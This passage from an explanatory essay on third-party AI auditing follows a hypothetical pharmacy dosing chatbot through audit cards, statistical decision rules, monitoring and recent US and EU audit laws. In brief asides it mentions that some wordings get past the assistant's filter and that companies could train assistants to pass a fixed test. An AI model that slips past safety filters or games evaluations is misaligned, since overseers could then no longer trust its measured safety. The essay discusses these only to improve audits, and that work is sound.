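| Limitations | The routine rate depends on only two unsafe answers. Under a stricter definition of "unsafe", the overall rate is 1.06%. Refusals don't count as unsafe. |
| Obsolete after | Any change to the model, provider, instructions, product data or filter. If only the mix of questions changes, recalculate the overall rate. |

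The entry on experience is unflattering to the auditors, but it helps readers understand where the audit is likely to be strong and weak. The pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose but may not know how to get a chatbot to misbehave, while a security firm might have the opposite problem.

Customers who read the card could see that the line on the chain's website is misleading. A fairer version, still short enough for the website, would be: "In March, an auditor we paid estimated that between 0.3% and 1.7% of our assistant's answers to dosing questions were unsafe."

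### Objections

Staufer and colleagues admit that careful reporting takes time, which auditors are often short of, and that small organisations may struggle. Their checklist puts the most important questions first, and they don't expect every question to apply to every audit. ISED suggests matching the amount of disclosure to the system's risk and potential impact. The pharmacy's auditor already had nearly all the facts on the card, because they are in the sampling plan, the contract and the test records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says it is still an open question what auditors should prioritise when they can't do everything. The survey suggests starting with the access, integrity and obsolescence criteria, since a few sentences on each would give readers information that most reports left out.

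A harder problem is that auditors can lie. Readers have no way to check that the pharmacy's auditor had never worked for the chain. Staufer and colleagues reply that fraud isn't unique to AI, and that other fields deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. This is only partly reassuring, because AI auditing has few such checks yet. Still, a false statement is easier to expose when it is specific. If the card says "we had not worked for the chain before", an old invoice can disprove it, but an auditor who wrote only "independent" could claim that the earlier work didn't affect its independence.

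Companies and auditors also have legitimate secrets. Staufer and colleagues recommend redactions but leave open who should see which parts of a card. ISED suggests one level of detail for the public, one for trusted bodies such as governments, and one for the system's developer or owner. The pharmacy's auditor could tell the public that some wordings get past the filter but give the wordings only to the chain and the model's developer.

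Secret test questions are harder to report on, because readers can't tell whether the questions were any good. ISED proposes explaining how the evaluators created and checked the questions, and possibly publishing artificial examples. The pharmacy's auditor could publish the number of questions on each topic and a few retired questions. Readers could then see that there were no questions about children's syrups, and the chain still couldn't train its assistant on the test.

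The most serious worry is that auditors will fill in the form without saying anything useful. In the survey, 18 of the 20 reports mentioned limitations, but typically in general terms and not in relation to particular choices of method. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. "Our tests may not capture all risks" is true of every audit, so it shouldn't earn credit. A useful entry identifies the weakness and, if possible, the direction of the likely error, as in "we tested only questions in fluent English, so the rate for other customers is probably higher". A reviewer from outside the audit could send back any entry that would fit another company's card equally well.

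It is also unclear how much even a well-written card helps. Staufer and colleagues didn't test whether readers understand audits better with one. The people Reuel and colleagues interviewed were generally positive about Evaluation Cards, and one praised the time the cards save, but the researchers haven't yet systematically studied how people use them. For the pharmacy, a simple test would be to show one group of customers the line on the website and another group the audit card, then ask both whether the audit shows that the assistant is safe enough for a clinic.

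## Using the result: decisions, rules and expiry

According to the pharmacy's audit card, probably between 0.3% and 1.7% of the shop assistant's answers to dosing questions are unsafe. The chain's limit of 1% lies inside that range, so the audit doesn't settle whether the assistant should stay on the website. Someone at the chain has to decide, preferably by a rule the chain chose before it saw the result.

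### Choosing the rule before the result

The rule needs a threshold, a default for inconclusive evidence, a named person who decides, and a trigger for retesting. The leading AI developers have published such frameworks for severe risks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

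For the pharmacy, the default matters most. If the chain has to show that the rate is under 1%, the shop's result fails, because the top of the interval is above 1%. If a critic has to show that the rate is over 1%, the same result passes, because the bottom of the interval is not above 1%. The chain should have the burden of proof, because it earns money from the assistant and, unlike its customers, can pay for more testing.

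Inconclusive evidence can still support some decisions. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, suggest checking whether the same action is justified under every credible possibility. Suppose pharmacists had found that the website's old search page gave unsafe dosing advice 2% of the time. The assistant would then be safer than the old page at every credible rate, from 0.3% to 1.7%, so there would be good reason to keep it running while the auditor collects more evidence. If the old page's rate were 1%, the assistant could be more or less safe, and the comparison wouldn't help the chain decide. The chain can't advertise "under 1%" in either case, because the assistant's rate could be as high as 1.7%.

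The chain also needs a separate, much stricter limit for answers that could kill, but such a limit is hard to test. Even if none of the 500 answers to complex questions could have killed anyone, the true rate for those questions could still be around 0.6%. If the shop gets 10,000 dosing questions a week, 500 of them complex, that would be about three such answers a week. The chain therefore can't rely on the audit alone. It could also have ordinary software check every dose against a fixed maximum before the customer sees it.

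Someone like the chain's chief pharmacist should decide, with the authority to switch the assistant off the same day. The head of online sales has too much to gain from keeping it on. The auditor shouldn't decide either, because how much risk to accept isn't a measurement question, and an auditor who had approved the assistant would have a reason to defend that approval at the next audit.

### Approval, refusal and limited release

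With the burden of proof on the chain, the possible decisions look like this:

| Decision | Evidence it requires | Where the chain stands |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for all dosing questions | The whole interval is at or below 1% | Not met for the shop, where the interval reaches 1.7% |
| Release for routine questions only | The interval for routine questions is at or below 1%, and complex questions reliably go to a pharmacist | Not yet met, because the routine interval is 0.05% to 1.4% |
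| Refuse | The whole interval is above 1% | Met for the clinic (about 1.7% to 3.5%), but not for the shop |

Full approval would take about 1,900 questions even with an efficient design, and the assistant might still miss the limit by chance. The limited release is easier to justify. If the auditor tested 750 more routine questions and found three more unsafe answers, the routine rate would still be 0.4% (5 in 1,250), but the upper end of the interval would fall to about 0.93%. The extra questions would take the pharmacists 75 hours.

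The limited release would also prevent many of the unsafe answers. The shop's customers now get 68 unsafe answers per 10,000 dosing questions, 30 of them to complex questions. If the software sent every complex question to a pharmacist, 38 would remain, or about 41 if it missed one complex question in ten. The website itself has to sort the questions, because Mukundan and colleagues warn that a limit recorded only in technical documents may have little effect on how people use a system.

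The auditor should decide in advance how many extra questions to ask. If the auditor keeps adding batches of 100 until the interval drops below 1%, each batch gives the assistant another chance to pass by luck. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks at the data, but the auditor has to choose one before starting.

After a refusal, the chain could improve the assistant and apply again for the clinic, as long as the auditor writes new questions.

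### When to test again

Frontier developers' policies often specify when to repeat evaluations, for instance during training and before and after deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The pharmacy's audit card lists changes that make its result obsolete, such as a new model. But the developer may change the model without telling anyone, so the pharmacy chain also has to monitor the assistant's answers.

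Suppose pharmacists check a random sample of 300 live answers to dosing questions each month. At a rate of 0.68%, they would expect to find about two unsafe answers. The chain could order a new audit whenever they find six or more. If the rate hasn't changed, they would still find that many by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly once every four or five years. If the rate had tripled to about 2%, the check would have a 57% chance of catching the increase in the first month and about an 80% chance within two months.

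These checks would take 30 hours of pharmacists' time a month. A smaller sample would take less time but miss more errors. Whatever the sample size, a single answer that could kill someone should be enough for the chief pharmacist to suspend that kind of question immediately.

### Do companies act on outside findings?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 18, 2026), Stephen Casper, who also co-wrote the audit card paper, and three colleagues looked for public evidence of this. They collected 449 reports on frontier AI published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings in them. They classed 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

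Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%). Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had been taken up in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

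The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A company may fix a problem quietly to avoid advertising a weakness, or fix it in the next model without crediting anyone. From public records alone, the share of findings that led to a fix could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. Some findings may also have been wrong, and because the study defines a response as a mitigation, a company that publicly refuted a finding would apparently count as not having responded. Some of the safeguards documented for the other 14% may not work.

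Even so, the study gives outsiders good reason not to assume that a published finding leads to a repair. It compares AI evaluators with overseers in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs could make AI companies more consistent. The pharmacy chain could adopt such a procedure by contract. For each kind of failure, it would publish what it changed and by when, and the auditor would test the change with new questions.

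### What governance frameworks asked for in early 2025

For the audit card paper, Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws and proposed laws, voluntary standards and the policies of six AI companies. For each part of the audit card, they gave a framework a 1 if it explicitly required or recommended reporting that part, and a 0 if it didn't. They scored company policies on whether the company disclosed the information.

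Fifteen frameworks covered what the evaluators tested, and 13 covered how they tested it. Only eight covered integrity, such as how a company chose and paid its auditors. Only two, the EU's rules and an international scientific report on AI safety, covered the auditors' access and resources. Of the six national or regional regulations in the survey, only the EU's covered integrity or access and resources.

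Because the only scores are 0 and 1, a framework with one sentence on conflicts of interest gets the same score as one with a detailed procedure. Some entries are also out of date. The US entry was an order by President Biden that is no longer in force, and the EU entry included the third draft of a code of practice that now has a final version.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's final code of practice for general-purpose AI came out in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most advanced models. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model for severe risks, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Developers send the results to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where that helps to assess or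 reduce the risks. The code requires evaluations to be internally and externally valid and reproducible, and testers must take account of the tools and scaffolds that people are expected to use with the model.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's new law as the first in the US to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with rules in California and New York that mostly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. From January 1, 2028, the law will require annual audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

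Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes the permanent, employee-level access that Anthropic promised in September; the access under the Act is narrower but compulsory. The auditor's report must list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the method and the information they reviewed, which is a good part of what an audit card contains. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

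The weakness of the Illinois law is that the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds, while the auditor checks compliance and internal controls. If the pharmacy chain could write its own thresholds, it could set its limit at 5% and pass an audit for the clinic with a rate of 2.64%. The audit provisions don't mention validity or require anyone to test a model where people use it. They also don't require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations. If a developer breaks its own framework, though, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

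California has started with the auditors instead. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems and models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to the California State Senate, the SB 813 scheme is voluntary and starts on January 1, and the organisations will have to be independent, have suitable expertise and use credible methodologies. The methodology requirement could come to include validity, depending on the standards the state's working groups identify. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that AB 1405 also bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in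 early 2027.

The federal government's order of June 2026 relies on government assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies are to build a classified benchmark of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder to game, but it also prevents independent experts from checking whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The Federation therefore recommends that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, act as third-party assessors, while the agencies make the final decision.

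Congress has not yet passed a law on the subject, though bills are pending. In September, OpenAI was backing one of them, the FRONTIER Act, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. In July, Hassabis had proposed a US-led body of this kind, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

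These rules mostly assume that someone can build a suitable test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and hard to predict how people will use a system in different settings.

The pharmacy's assistant also falls outside most of them. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An assistant that gives 68 people a week the wrong dose, each in a separate conversation, wouldn't meet this definition.

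### The validity case

Mukundan and colleagues propose a rule that would suit the pharmacy better. An institution that relies on AI for something consequential would have to prepare a validity case, a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim behind that use, including claims that a product's interface only implies. For example, if the chain invites customers on its website to "ask about your medicines", it would have to show that the assistant is fit to answer.

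The proposal divides the burden of proof. The provider (here the model's developer) supplies evidence of what the model can do and where it is known to fail. The deployer (the chain) has to show that this evidence applies to its own customers and software, and justify how it uses the assistant. An assessor then examines whether the evidence supports the claimed use. This division is sensible because the developer can't test its model for every shop, and the chain can't rely on the developer's exam score alone.

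Research on medical chatbots shows why the chain's share of the work matters. Mukundan and colleagues describe a study by Draelos and colleagues in which doctors judged 888 answers from four public chatbots to 222 medical questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot, but the study didn't estimate how often chatbots give unsafe answers in routine use. In a second study, by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Those helped by a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their usual resources, even though the models did well on their own. Newer models may do better, but the chain would have to show this with its own customers.

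The assessor can reach four findings, each with its own consequence. The pharmacy examples are additions.

| Finding | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it | "Our assistant is safe" |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get more evidence, narrow the use or wait | "Under 1%" in the shop |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Allow only that use, and monitor it | Routine questions, if the 750 extra tests go well |
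| The evidence contradicts the claim | Suspend the affected use, investigate and reconsider past decisions | "Under 1%" in the clinic |

The last response goes further than a retest. If the clinic had already been using the assistant, the chain would have to search the logs for patients who got similar advice and warn them. The validity case also has to state who can suspend the system and which changes, such as a new model, patient population or workflow, require a new assessment.

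### Fixed thresholds or a case for each use

A regulator could instead require every medical chatbot to score under 1% on a standard test. This rule would be easy to check and would treat competitors alike, and companies couldn't argue for exceptions after a bad result. But the result would depend heavily on the mix of questions. If half the questions were complex, the pharmacy's assistant would fail with 3.2%, although its estimated rate in the shop is 0.68%. If one question in twenty was complex, it could pass and then be used in the clinic, where its rate is 2.64%. Companies would also train their assistants to pass that test.

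A validity case avoids these problems but gives the assessor much more discretion. Two assessors could accept different evidence for the same assistant, and a company with good lawyers could make weak evidence sound convincing. Preparing a separate case for every chatbot would also be expensive, even if deployers reused the provider's evidence. Mukundan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether assessors would reach consistent conclusions or whether decisions would improve. They also acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance by itself.

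The two approaches can be combined. Mukundan and colleagues reject a universal accuracy threshold, but they want assessors to set the standard of evidence for each claim, before testing where possible, considering how severe and reversible the errors are and what the alternatives would be. The pharmacy chain could use a validity case to justify its 1% limit for the shop, let independent pharmacists and customers object, and then treat the limit as fixed. If the chain later wanted 2%, it would have to make the case again and pass a new test. A regulator could still set one limit for everyone on the gravest errors, since an overdose that would kill a baby is equally unacceptable in a shop and a clinic.
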